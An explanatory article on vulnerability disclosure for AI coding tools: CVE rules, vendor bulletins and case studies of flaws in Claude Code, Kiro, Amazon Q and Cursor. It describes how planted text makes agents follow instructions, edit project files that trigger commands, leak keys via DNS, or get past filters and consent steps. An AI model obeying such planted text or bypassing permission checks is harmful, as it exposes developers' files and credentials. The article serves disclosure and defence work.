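# Vulnerability disclosure for AI coding tools: CVE eligibility, security bulletins and proactive reporting

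## How software flaws are reported, numbered and announced

An AI coding tool, or coding agent, is a program in which a language model reads a software project, edits files and runs commands for a developer. Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex CLI are among the best known. Like other software, these tools contain flaws, some of which let a stranger read a developer's files or run programs on their machine. In vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it to the tool's maker, who fixes it and tells users. A public numbering system, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), gives the flaw an ID that everyone can use to refer to it.

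How much a flaw matters depends on what the tool can access. The first assistants only suggested the next few lines of code. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) dates the current generation from 2024. These tools read the file system, run commands in the shell (the operating system's command line), browse the web and call outside services. A shell command has all the powers of the account that runs it, and an agent normally runs under the developer's own account. Unless a sandbox or a permission rule blocks them, the agent's commands can access the source code of other projects, cloud passwords in configuration files and servers on the company network.

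The agent also has its own key for paid access to the model. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), an investigation of Claude Code for the security company Check Point, showed that a thief with such a key could run up charges and also open files that other members of the same team had uploaded to a shared workspace.

Many companies also run agents in automated builds, where a server compiles, tests and releases software unattended. The server often holds the keys for publishing the product. Check Point Research warned, when writing about a flaw in Codex CLI, that a compromise of the build can spread to the finished packages and then to anyone who installs them.

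### The model, the harness and planted text

The language model only takes in text and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around it that passes text to the model, runs the commands the model proposes and enforces permissions. When the model's output contains a request to run the project's tests, the harness checks whether the rules allow it, may ask the developer for approval, then runs the command and returns the result to the model as text.

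Prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads, which the model then follows as an instruction. For example, a stranger might file a bug report on a public project with a last line asking any assistant that summarises the report to finish with the word "marmalade". When a developer asks an agent to summarise the day's bug reports, the summary ends in "marmalade", although nobody with authority over the agent wanted that word. Maloyan and Namiot explain that this happens because a language model handles instructions and data along the same pathway, with no firm boundary between them.

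If the planted line calls for a command instead of a word, the outcome depends heavily on the harness, which may block the command, ask the developer or run it. A successful attack may therefore involve a model that followed the wrong text, a harness that allowed too much, or both. Vendors can fix a harness much as they fix any other program. Making a model reliably ignore planted text is harder, and no vendor has a complete remedy.

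The distinction also determines which team a report goes to. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the disclosure project disclose.io, describes a data-theft attack on xAI's assistant that the security firm Adversa AI reported in June 2026. According to Adversa, "every control that bounds this attack sits in the harness around the agent". *Policy Pulse* concludes that a company which sends everything labelled "AI vulnerability" to its model-safety team will send this whole class of flaw to the wrong people.

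### The path of one flaw

The usual procedure, coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), is to report a flaw privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a long-standing coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. In each phase, participants ask what they should do with what they know and who else needs to know it.

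Donenfeld and Vanunu reported three Claude Code flaws through this process. All three concerned files that come with a project when a developer downloads it.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Vendor's notice | Public label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands in project settings ran after an unclear warning | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 29 August 2025 | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 |
| Project commands ran before the user had answered the warning | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 3 October 2025 | CVE-2025-59536 |
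| The access key left the machine before the user had answered | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 | CVE-2026-21852 |

The middle one is a good example. When Claude Code starts in a new folder, it asks whether the user trusts the files there. A project can list helper programs for Claude Code to start, and the researchers found that the project's own settings could approve those helpers in advance. When they replaced a helper with a command that opens the calculator, the calculator opened before the user had answered the trust question. The fault was entirely in the harness and did not involve prompt injection.

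On 3 September the researchers reported the flaw to Anthropic and, for the time being, told nobody else. Keeping it private at this stage protects customers, because announcing a flaw before a fix exists mostly helps attackers. If a researcher publishes before telling the vendor, customers and attackers learn of the flaw on the same day.

During triage, the next step, the vendor tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is a real flaw, ranks it against other work and answers the reporter. If the vendor rejects the report, the flaw may get no fix, number or notice unless the reporter appeals or goes public. Poor information in a report makes a wrong rejection more likely. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told them that a useful report needs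 the model, its version and the route by which the reporter reached it, for example a website or another company's coding tool. Of these details, most forms had a standard field only for the model's name.

Anthropic had its fix in place on 22 September, and the public notice followed eleven days later. A gap like this is ordinary and gives installations time to update before attackers learn where to look. During the gap, the reporter normally checks that the fix works, and customers with automatic updates receive it without knowing why. A fix that is never announced is called a silent fix. Customers who update by hand then see no reason to hurry, or, if they already have the new version, to check what happened on the old one.

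The flaw's CVE number came from GitHub, which hosts Claude Code's public project page, rather than from Anthropic. GitHub was the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for the flaw, meaning an organisation that may assign CVE identifiers within a stated scope. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), a European database's copy of the record, shows that GitHub reserved the number on 17 September and published the record on 3 October. A reserved number lets the parties refer to the flaw in private. Once the number is public, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) allow the CNA at most 72 hours to publish the record. CNAs sometimes miss this deadline, so customers who look up the number find no record. *Contacting the CVE Program*, from the American non-profit MITRE, provides a way to report such "reserved but public" numbers. If a vendor is not a CNA and will not ask for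 a number, the finder can apply to MITRE, which acts as a CNA of last resort.

The published record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), identifies the product, the affected versions (everything before 1.0.111) and the type of flaw. The security bulletin, or advisory, is the vendor's message to users. GCVE's *GHSA-4fgq-fpq9-mr3g* (2025) reproduces Anthropic's bulletin, which is a few sentences long. It explains that code in a project could run before the user accepted the trust dialog, and that an attack required the user to start the tool in an untrusted directory. It states that users with automatic updates already had the fix, advises others to update, and thanks the reporter. It does not explain how to check whether a project had already exploited the flaw, which a customer who had opened unfamiliar projects in September might have wanted to know.

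Customers also depend on the vendor to describe flaws accurately. *Policy Pulse* reports that Citrix, a maker of networking products, announced a flaw on 30 June 2026 and said it could knock a device offline. In mid-August the firm watchTowr demonstrated that an attacker could use it to take over the device without logging in. Until then, anyone who set priorities by the original notice had ranked the repair too low.

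In the last step, a program called a scanner compares the software a company has installed with databases of known flaws and alerts the security team to any match. The main American database had an entry for CVE-2025-59536 within an hour of the record's publication. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), dated the same day, lists the flaw under the exact package name developers use to install Claude Code, which a package scanner needs to find a match. But a scanner that examines only a project's own components can miss a tool installed on the developer's laptop.

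This link has weakened since. NIST, the standards agency that runs the American database, used to aim to add severity scores and product lists to every CVE record (NIST, 2026). Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and on 15 April 2026 the agency began adding these details only to priority flaws. According to SecurityWeek, these are flaws with known exploitation, flaws in software that federal agencies use, and flaws in software that the government classes as critical. The rest still get an entry, but a scanner that relies on NIST's product lists may have no product data to match.

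The first flaw in the table had a bulletin but no CVE. Donenfeld and Vanunu give only a GitHub advisory number for it, and GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) also lists it under that number. A scanner that reads GitHub's advisories could have raised an alert, but a security team that tracks its work by CVE would have had nothing to track. According to *Policy Pulse*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies in August 2026 that CVE is not a comprehensive list and that they should also repair flaws outside it.

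### Bounties, disclosure programmes and bulletins

In a bug bounty, a vendor offers money for certain kinds of flaw, often through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, and excludes others in its terms. A vulnerability disclosure programme sets out where to send reports, how soon to expect an answer, and how long the finder should wait before publishing. Vendors use security bulletins to tell users about flaws. A bounty doesn't determine how reports come in or what users are told, although vendors sometimes cite one as evidence that they handle disclosure well.

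A company can pay researchers for reporting flaws without telling its customers about them, or publish security bulletins without paying anyone. A refusal to pay does not show that a flaw is harmless. Longpre and colleagues note that Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its reward programme, directing the fourth to other channels. The CVE rules also keep payment separate from numbering by requiring a CNA to offer a way to request an identifier without terms that would obstruct assignment or publication.

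Users need a bulletin no matter who found the flaw. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises maintainers to disclose publicly even when the reporter is one of their own, so that everyone affected can act.

### Four levels of evidence

People who argue about whether a flaw deserves a number or a notice are often arguing about how much proof to require. Four levels cover most cases:

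1. A plausible weakness. Somebody has a reasoned account of how an attack could work, for instance that a project's settings file can approve the project's own commands, but has not shown it working.
2. A proof of concept. Somebody has made it work without attacking a real victim. The calculator was one.
3. Exploitation in the wild. An attacker has used the flaw against real targets.
4. A completed compromise. The attack has reached its goal, such as stolen credentials or malicious code running on a victim's machine.

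The upper two levels, exploitation and completed compromise, are easy to confuse. An attacker can exploit a flaw against a real company but obtain only a key that expired the week before, which falls short of a completed compromise. American federal policy treats the two separately. Exploitation of a flaw anywhere can shorten an agency's deadline for repairing it. In some cases, the agency must also check its own system for signs of compromise, according to Inside Privacy's report on a 2026 directive.

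Each level also reflects what people know, which can lag behind what has happened. Within seven hours of publication, the record for CVE-2025-59536 carried the assessment "Exploitation: none". A proof of concept had existed for a month by then, but it was private, and the researchers did not publish their account until 25 February 2026. Exploitation can also go unnoticed. In the researchers' test of the first flaw, the session looked normal even though the project's command had already run in the background, so a real victim might have had nothing to report.

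### Where coding agents strain the process

Triage assumes that a vendor can follow the reporter's steps and see the same result, but a language model can respond differently to the same input. Maloyan and Namiot cite one set of 314 test attacks on coding tools with success rates between 41% and 84%, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that a tool is safe from such an attack. Confirming a fix is even harder. They also cite other researchers' results for a commercial filter that reportedly let through less than 5% of attacks, but let through 93% once the attackers adapted to it. Success rates can also change without any visible release. Adversa also tried its technique on Google's Gemini and found that it worked much less often by August 2026.

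Behaviour also depends on configuration. Two developers with the same version of Claude Code could have had different exposure to CVE-2025-59536, because the danger came from settings inside the project each of them opened. A CVE record works best when a flaw can be identified by product and version range, so it is less suited to flaws that appear only under certain permissions, with certain helpers connected, or with certain models.

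New versions come out quickly and often install themselves. Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* lists the first flaw as affecting versions before 1.0.87, and the second affected versions before 1.0.111. By Check Point's dates, the version number rose by 24 in the 27 days between the two fixes. Automatic updates protect users well by closing most of the gap between a fix and its deployment. They cannot undo earlier harm, however, so users still need a bulletin, even if it looks unnecessary because most of them have the fix by the time it appears. The December fix for the third flaw stopped Claude Code from sending out keys before the user had answered the trust question. Any key already sent to an attacker would have stayed valid until its owner cancelled it, and the owner needed a notice to know there was a reason to do so.

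## What the CVE rules count as a vulnerability

Anthropic published a notice for each of the three Claude Code flaws that Check Point's researchers reported in 2025, but only two of the flaws have a CVE number. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) first determines whether a problem is a vulnerability, and then whether to assign it a number. The CVE Program's Operational Rules govern both steps. The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026.

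In the CVE rules, MUST and MUST NOT mark requirements, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT mark recommendations, and MAY leaves the choice to the CNA. Most of the instructions on what counts as a vulnerability are recommendations, so a CNA can depart from them without breaking a rule. Every CNA answers to a Root, which oversees a group of CNAs and decides cases where an assignment is disputed or refused. If a CNA seriously or repeatedly breaks the rules, its Root MUST review the matter, and the CVE Board, which approves the rules, MAY revoke the CNA's status.

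### The definition

Rule 4.1 defines a vulnerability as "one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means an attacker could read something, change something or stop something working. A weakness counts if someone can exploit it, even if no one has, and no other rule requires an attack on a real victim before a CVE number is assigned.

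Published records support this. CISA adds an assessment of exploitation to many of them. *CWE-1427*, from Luxembourg's incident response centre CIRCL, lists records labelled as prompt injection. In early December 2026 it showed ten of them in full, none of which CISA had marked as exploited. CISA had marked six as having no known exploitation and four as having a proof of concept. Radical Notion's *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* counted 34 CVE records for Claude Code by about mid-2026, none of them in CISA's catalogue of flaws known to be exploited.

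A second clause of the definition covers conditions that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Claude Code's trust question sets an explicit policy that a project's commands will not run until the user has agreed. Implicit policies are harder to identify. For example, most developers would assume that opening a bug report can't send their passwords to a stranger, even without a written guarantee. A vendor's threat model, which describes the attackers and situations the product should withstand, is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of the policy. Rule 4.4 leaves such cases to the CNA's judgment.

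CNAs can use that judgment to set narrower criteria. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, the CNA for a family of programming languages, counts an issue as a vulnerability only if it violates the product's intended security model. A flaw may not qualify if an attack depends on users ignoring warnings or disabling security features. Under criteria like these, a vendor's documentation matters much more in deciding what qualifies.

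### Evidence and publication

Under rule 4.2.2, a CNA that has found a vulnerability SHOULD assign it a CVE number if the CNA has reasonable evidence of the flaw, someone has published the flaw or is expected to, and the flaw is within the CNA's scope.

The rules don't define reasonable evidence. A proof of concept would normally be enough, and a sound analysis of the code might be too. The rules also set no minimum success rate, so an attack on a coding agent that works one time in five still shows that the flaw is exploitable. Overloaded maintainers would like more than the minimum. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation asked reporters to supply a proof of concept, tests and a proposed repair where possible, according to notes from a July 2026 forum (CVE Program, 2026).

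The publication condition gives vendors more discretion. A CNA MUST NOT assign a number to a flaw that it doesn't intend to publish, unless it expects someone else to, so a vendor that plans a silent fix is barred from assigning one. But under another part of rule 4.2.2, a CNA SHOULD both publish and assign if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess the risk.

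Amazon published a CVE record for a flaw in Kiro Web, the hosted version of its coding tool, although vendors of tools that update themselves can argue that nobody else needs to act. According to the record, dated 25 November 2026 and reproduced by CIRCL, planted content could run commands in a subscriber's hosted workspace, and customers don't need to do anything because Amazon has already dealt with the flaw. The record lists five models with which the attack could work, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, and gives the affected period as dates instead of version numbers. CVE records can evidently describe a flaw that depends on the model, at least in prose.

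The Claude Code flaw that received no CVE number seems to have met all three conditions. The researchers had demonstrated it, Anthropic had published a notice, and GitHub assigned a number to another flaw in the same product a few weeks later. Under rule 4.1.1, CNAs SHOULD also agree when a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability. But both instructions are recommendations, so leaving the flaw without a number did not break any rule.

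### The rules that decide coding-tool cases

Several rules come up repeatedly when researchers and vendors disagree about a coding tool. If a rule had a different number in the previous version, 4.1.0, the old number follows in brackets.

| Rule | Situation | Instruction to the CNA |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.3 (4.1.4) | The product has insecure default settings | SHOULD treat them as vulnerabilities |
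| 4.1.6 (4.1.7) | An attacker gets past an inherently imperfect detection method | SHOULD NOT treat this as a vulnerability, with exceptions |
| 4.1.11 (4.1.12) | A vendor updates a library its product uses | MUST NOT treat the update as a vulnerability |
| 4.2.3 | The product uses AI | MUST NOT decide on that basis alone |
| 4.2.7 | No fix exists | SHOULD assign a number anyway |
| 4.2.13 | Several products share the vulnerable code | MUST NOT assign more than one number |
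| 4.2.14 | Several products are vulnerable because they use the same specification | MUST assign one number each if a secure way to use it exists, and a single number if none does |
| 4.4.3 | The CNA can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort | SHOULD assign a number |

**Default settings.** A coding tool's defaults determine which commands run without approval and which project files it loads at startup. A CNA MUST make a reasonable effort to understand them. It SHOULD count a default as a vulnerability if it behaves in a surprising or poorly documented way, or if it allows direct exploitation. It MAY decide that a default is not a vulnerability if it is widely known and consistently well documented. A default could be both well documented and directly exploitable, in which case the CNA has to decide whether to count it. According to the rule, these decisions may attract more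 disputes than others.

If an authorised user makes a well-documented change to a default setting, a CNA SHOULD NOT count the result as a vulnerability. A written warning can affect the decision, as it did for CVE-2026-35022, a Claude Code record published in April 2026 according to GCVE's *Claude Code*. The record concerned the option that runs Claude Code without asking the user questions. The CNA later rejected the record in a notice that the search service Vulners reproduces. It concluded that the behaviour was intended because the option's help text warns people to use it only in directories they trust.

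This fits the rule, since the user has to choose the option. But automated builds need a mode without questions because nobody is there to answer them, and a build server may handle code from strangers. A warning in the help text does little to protect a company whose engineer set up the build a year ago.

**Imperfect detection.** Some tools use a filter that estimates whether a piece of text is a prompt injection. No such filter catches everything, so under rule 4.1.6 a way past it doesn't normally qualify for a CVE ID. The listed exceptions are when the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. The commercial filter described earlier reportedly let through 93% of attacks once attackers had adapted to it, and CNAs could disagree about whether that makes it fundamentally ineffective or just imperfect.

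Bypassing a permission check is a stronger candidate for a CVE number than bypassing a filter. If a harness is supposed to require approval before running any command, and an attacker finds a command that runs without it, a specific control has failed. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists a record of this kind from August 2026, in which planted text bypassed the consent step in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a toolkit for building agents. Vendors may still describe a command check as a best-effort safeguard, which would bring it closer to rule 4.1.6.

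Most programs contain libraries, which are pieces of code that other people wrote. When a library has a flaw, the CVE ID is assigned to the library, and products that install the fixed version don't get their own. Otherwise one flaw could produce thousands of CVE records. A vendor that is a CNA and learns of a flaw in a library it uses MUST notify the library's supplier and let that supplier assign the ID first, provided the supplier is also a CNA.

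This can hide a flaw from the tool's users, because someone who looks up the tool by name may find nothing unless the vendor's notice cites the library's CVE ID. Rule 4.1.11 recommends that citation but does not require it. The rule also does not settle whether the tool used the library wrongly, the question in a later dispute over Claude Code's network sandbox.

If three coding tools include the same faulty file-reading routine, they share one CVE ID. If each company wrote its own routine and made the same mistake, each tool SHOULD have its own CVE ID. The same applies if the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can't tell whether the tools share the code.

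The rules are harder to apply to specifications. If developers can use a specification securely, the products that use it insecurely are at fault and each MUST have its own CVE ID. If they can't, the specification is at fault and MUST have just one. A company that publishes a protocol therefore has an interest in arguing that developers can use it securely, because the CVE IDs then go to other people's products. A dispute covered later, over a protocol that many coding tools use, is largely about whether the protocol or the products are at fault.

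An attack on an agent often needs both a model that follows instructions planted by an attacker and a harness that allows too much. Under the CVE rules, CNAs SHOULD consider whether each weakness can be fixed independently. If a vendor can fix the harness without changing the model, the harness flaw can have its own CVE ID, even though the model remains easy to fool. If two conditions cause a flaw only in combination, the CNA SHOULD treat them as one vulnerability.

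Under rule 4.2.3, a vendor can't refuse to assign a CVE number merely because the problem involves a language model. It can still refuse for another reason, such as the behaviour having no effect on security. Rule 4.2.7, which covers missing fixes, matters because nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. If assignment depended on having one, the number might never be assigned.

Rule 4.4.3 can help researchers only when the CNA admits that it can't decide, so it doesn't apply when a vendor is confident that its product works as intended. Rule 4.1.13 may matter more in the long run because it allows CNAs to recognise new kinds of vulnerability as technology and attitudes change, as they did with protocols that send data unencrypted. CNAs could also come to treat running a stranger's project with a developer's full permissions as a vulnerability.

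### What changed in August 2026

The new version doesn't apply retroactively to existing assignments. Decisions made between 14 May 2025 and 24 August 2026 fell under version 4.1.0, so vendors and researchers writing then may cite different rule numbers and sometimes different wording.

The CVE Program's earlier rule on default settings was one sentence recommending that CNAs treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities. Version 4.2.0 keeps that recommendation and explicitly recommends assigning a CVE ID when a default is surprising. It also gives vendors written grounds for refusing one when the default is well documented and widely known.

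The exception for detection methods has also changed. Version 4.1.0 gave the example of a product that explicitly claims to detect a pattern and fails to. The new examples concern how well the method works, and the rule now covers both detection and techniques that make exploitation harder. Advertising claims can still count, because rule 4.4 lists the violation of a security claim among the matters for judgment, but researchers can no longer cite a rule that uses such a claim as its example.

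Two further changes help people who request a CVE number. First, a CNA must now offer a way to request one without obstructive terms. If it doesn't, it loses its right to decide first, and the requester can go to another CNA. The second change concerns flaws that are still private.

### When a CNA declines

Under the CVE Program's first refusal system, the CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign a number. That CNA is often the company that makes the product, so the decision goes to the people who know the product best but also have the most to lose from an embarrassing record. The Root is the safeguard, and its strength depends on whether the flaw is public.

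For a public flaw, the steps are:

1. The person who wants a number contacts the CNA with the most appropriate scope.
2. The CNA has 72 hours to respond. A refusal, silence, or a policy already stating that it won't assign all lead to the next step.
3. The Root MUST decide for itself whether a vulnerability exists.
4. If it finds one, the Root MUST direct another CNA or a CNA of last resort to assign a number, no later than 72 hours after the Root learned of the refusal.

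If the Root learns of the refusal immediately, the process takes at most six days. The vendor can't block it by staying silent, and the Root doesn't have to accept the vendor's view of its own product.

For a private flaw, the requester MUST use the disputes process if the CNA finds that no vulnerability exists, and the Operational Rules give no deadline for an answer. If the CNA accepts that the flaw exists but won't assign a CVE ID, a requester who is also a CNA with suitable scope MAY assign one without a dispute, or ask a CNA of last resort to do it. Version 4.1.0 of the rules required the disputes process for every refusal involving a private flaw, even when both sides agreed that the flaw was real.

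The two paths give a researcher whose private report has been turned down an incentive to publish, because a dispute has no stated deadline and publishing starts a 72-hour one. Publishing may be reasonable if the vendor insists that there is no flaw to protect users from, but if the vendor is wrong, attackers learn of an unrepaired flaw.

The deadlines are also workable only if somebody has time to meet them. At the July 2026 forum, Daniel Larson of CISA said that CNAs of last resort may have to decide on incomplete technical information and that they depend on suppliers that are themselves overloaded. Responsibility is also sometimes unclear. For example, MITRE's CNA of last resort doesn't handle matters that belong to CISA's separate hierarchy. A CNA of last resort MAY also save effort by not publishing its own advisory, so a CVE ID obtained this way can come with less information for users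 than a vendor's bulletin.

### Disputed and rejected records

Anyone may dispute a finding that a vulnerability does or doesn't exist, the assignment of a CVE ID, or the content of a CVE record. The CNA SHOULD first try to settle the dispute with the people involved. If that fails, they MUST follow a separate disputes policy.

A record can stay public while the disagreement continues, but it must carry a "disputed" tag and an explanation. *CVE-2026-35021 Detail*, from NVD, the main American vulnerability database, shows this tag on a Claude Code record. The record describes a way to run commands through malicious file paths when the tool opens an editor for the user's prompt. A CNA may instead reject a published record, as happened with CVE-2026-35022, but must give its reasons. A security team can read a disputed record and decide whether the flaw matters in its own setting, whereas a rejection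 withdraws the CVE number.

Some disputes are never resolved, and the people who run the programme disagree about whether that is a problem. According to CVE Board minutes from 1 October 2025, some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision, while others saw more value in leaving both accounts on the record for users to judge (CVE Board, 2025).

### Which CNA covers which tool

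A CNA MUST NOT assign CVE IDs outside its approved scope, which the CVE Program publishes in its list of partners. Vendors SHOULD define their scope in reasonably broad terms, but they can exclude specific products.

OpenAI, which makes Codex CLI, is a CNA for vulnerabilities in its own products and services. Its assignment policy (OpenAI, 2025) commits it to assigning CVE IDs to security issues that outsiders report, but doesn't cover flaws that its own staff find through the company's standard internal security processes. The CVE rules make no such distinction and recommend publishing any vulnerability that could cause significant harm. A flaw that staff find could put users at the same risk as one that an outsider reports.

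Callahan reports in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. As a CNA, Anthropic covers the software, services and open-source projects it develops, maintains or distributes, including Claude Code. Anthropic, rather than GitHub, now makes the initial decision on whether a reported problem in Claude Code is a vulnerability.

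Amazon assigns CVE numbers for Kiro, with MITRE as its Root. Flaws in Cursor also have CVE records. NVD's *CVE-2026-61613 Detail* describes a flaw in Cursor's hosted agent that let web content run code inside the agent's container until a fix on 31 March 2026.

Other CNAs cover software used with coding tools. Dumbris (2026) reports in *CSAI Is Now Issuing CVEs for MCP Servers* that the Cloud Security Alliance's CSAI Foundation became a CNA in April 2026. Its scope explicitly includes MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside services through the Model Context Protocol. Some research companies can assign CVE IDs to flaws in other organizations' products. For example, the scope AISLE (2026) announced in August includes flaws discovered in third-party software that no other CNA covers. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would give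 AI companies a similar role.

These wider scopes help most with small projects whose makers are not CNAs. A researcher can't use them to bypass OpenAI or Anthropic, because the vendor's own scope takes priority. CNAs SHOULD also ask whether someone has already requested a CVE number elsewhere, and consider the outcome of that request.

### The AI Working Group's playbook

The CVE Board's October 2025 minutes describe a draft playbook from the CVE Program's AI Working Group, with more specific advice for organisations that release products with AI in them. The playbook covers prompt injection and flaws in the way software loads model files, and is meant to clarify when a problem in an AI system should receive a CVE number.

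The group thought that most issues arise in the applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. This view supports assigning CVE IDs to flaws in coding tools. An application has a maker, a version and usually a fix, so a flaw in one fits a CVE record much better than a model's general tendency to follow planted text. But a vendor could take the view too far by treating everything the model does as outside the application. A working attack might then not count as a vulnerability in any product, even though the harness carried out the command.

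At that meeting the playbook was still a draft, and participants were discussing whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post. They also asked for precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit. The August 2026 rules don't list a playbook among their related documents, and only rule 4.2.3 mentions artificial intelligence. CNAs therefore still rely mostly on general principles when they apply the rules to coding agents.

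### How few records carry the prompt-injection label

Every CVE record must state the type or cause of the flaw, and should use a class from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of flaw types. The class for prompt injection is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It covers products that build a model's input from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing the developer's instructions from someone else's text.

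Few records use CWE-1427. An earlier listing, *CWE 1427*, had seven, including flaws in the Windsurf editor and in Salesforce's coding tools. GCVE's list had 19 around August 2026, and CIRCL's had 32 in early December. By comparison, the whole CVE catalogue gained 48,171 records in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

Even the 32 include some that don't belong. One concerns IBM's operating system for business servers, and its description doesn't mention a language model. Another concerns an installer from Johnson Controls, and its description mentions LLM prompting only by repeating the name of the class. Both are about programs that may load a component from the wrong place, which is CWE-427, so someone probably typed an extra digit and entered CWE-1427.

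The count of CVE records under CWE-1427, the prompt-injection class, misses many more flaws than it wrongly includes. Claude Code alone had 34 CVE records by mid-2026, more than the whole class has now. Many flaws in coding tools are ordinary software mistakes in the harness, and a CNA will file them under classes such as command injection or missing authentication. Amazon filed the Kiro Web record under both command injection and CWE-1427. If it had entered only command injection, the count would not include the record.

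Under the guidance for CWE-1427, a prompt injection may fit a different class better if the product built its prompt from third-party sources that it should not have trusted. The typical attack on a coding agent works this way, with text planted in a web page, a bug report or a downloaded project. CNAs don't apply the guidance consistently. VulnCheck, a security company that is also a CNA, filed two flaws of this kind under CWE-1427 in October 2026. A search for CWE-1427 therefore finds some of these attacks and misses others.

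## Over thirty flaws in AI code editors and how they were recorded

In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, a study of the AI tools in code editors. It is named after the IDE (integrated development environment), an editor that can also build, run and test code. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Marzouk had found more than 30 flaws over six months. They affected more than ten products, including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot and Cline. Marzouk was most surprised that some of the attacks worked on every AI editor in the study.

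By the time of that report, 24 of the flaws, about three in four, had CVE identifiers, and at least seven did not. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which makes Kiro, had published a security bulletin, and Anthropic had added a warning to Claude Code's documentation. Marzouk had found the flaws by testing products, not by investigating attacks on real victims.

### How an agent's edit can trigger an older feature

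Code editors automatically read a project's settings to learn which program should check the code, start tasks that the project lists, and fetch web pages that describe the format of a data file. These features are years older than coding agents. Their designers assumed that a person had written the project's files or had at least chosen to open them.

An agent can write those files. In an attack, planted text causes the model to edit one, and the harness allows the edit because changing a file inside the project looks harmless. The editor then reacts to the changed file as it always has, which may involve running a program or contacting an attacker's server. The agent never requests to run a command, so a rule requiring approval for commands doesn't apply.

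Kiro had a flaw of this type, CVE-2026-10591. According to AWS, Kiro's file-writing tool had too few restrictions. Planted instructions could make the tool change the project's task list, and the editor could then run a task when someone opened the folder. AWS fixed the flaw in version 0.11.

The fault in such a product could be assigned to either the editor or the agent. The editor's task feature worked as designed, and the agent only wrote a file. AWS placed the fault in Kiro's writing tool, where it could fix the problem without removing a feature that developers use. The same reasoning probably explains how a few shared methods led to 24 CVE numbers. Several of these editors are built on Microsoft's VS Code and share its older features, but each has its own agent and its own rules about which files the agent may change. If CNAs had placed the fault in the shared features, they would have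 assigned far fewer numbers.

### Four kinds of public record

The outcomes of IDEsaster cover most of what can happen to a flaw once a vendor knows about it.

| Record | What a scanner finds | What a security team finds | What a later researcher finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE record | A match, if the product name and version are right | A number to track, usually with a severity score and a link to the vendor's notice | An entry to search, count and compare across vendors |
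| Vendor bulletin without a CVE number | A match only if the scanner reads that vendor's notices | The fix and any workaround, if the team follows the vendor | A page on the vendor's site |
| Documentation warning | Nothing | General advice, often without a date or affected versions | A change that shows up only against an older copy of the page |
| No record | Nothing | Nothing, unless the finder goes public | The finder's account, if there is one |

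The researcher behind the security blog Embrace The Red reported two similar flaws from 2025, one in Claude Code and one in Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant. Both could leak a developer's keys through DNS lookups, the requests a computer makes to find a website's address. The Claude Code flaw received a CVE number, CVE-2025-55284. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, Amazon confirmed the other flaw and fixed it without an advisory or a CVE number.

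A second flaw in Amazon Q let planted text run commands on the developer's machine. Embrace The Red considered it equal in impact to CVE-2025-53773, a flaw Microsoft had fixed in GitHub Copilot. As with the first Amazon Q flaw, AWS fixed this one without assigning a CVE number.

The blog published these findings in August 2025. On 7 October AWS issued a bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), citing the blog's posts as the reason. Until then, users of an extension with more than a million downloads had to learn of the flaws from the blog. According to AWS, the Amazon Q attacks required an open chat session and intentional access to a malicious file. Marzouk counted this bulletin among the outcomes of IDEsaster.

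AWS has since assigned CVE numbers to several flaws in Kiro and published bulletins for them. At least part of the increase in CVE records for AWS's coding tools between 2025 and 2026 came from a change in how AWS recorded flaws, so the count alone doesn't show that the tools became less secure.

Anthropic responded to Marzouk's finding with a warning in its documentation, an approach that suits a risk no update can remove. Such a warning can reach new users before they make a mistake, but existing users are unlikely to reread the manual, and the warning gives them no reason to check whether they have already been affected. It can also weaken the case for assigning a CVE number later, as the help text did for CVE-2026-35022.

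### The notice for CVE-2025-55284

Anthropic's bulletin for the Claude Code leak has five sentences. MITRE's CVE record, *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), repeats most of them. Other databases copy the text and add their own fields.

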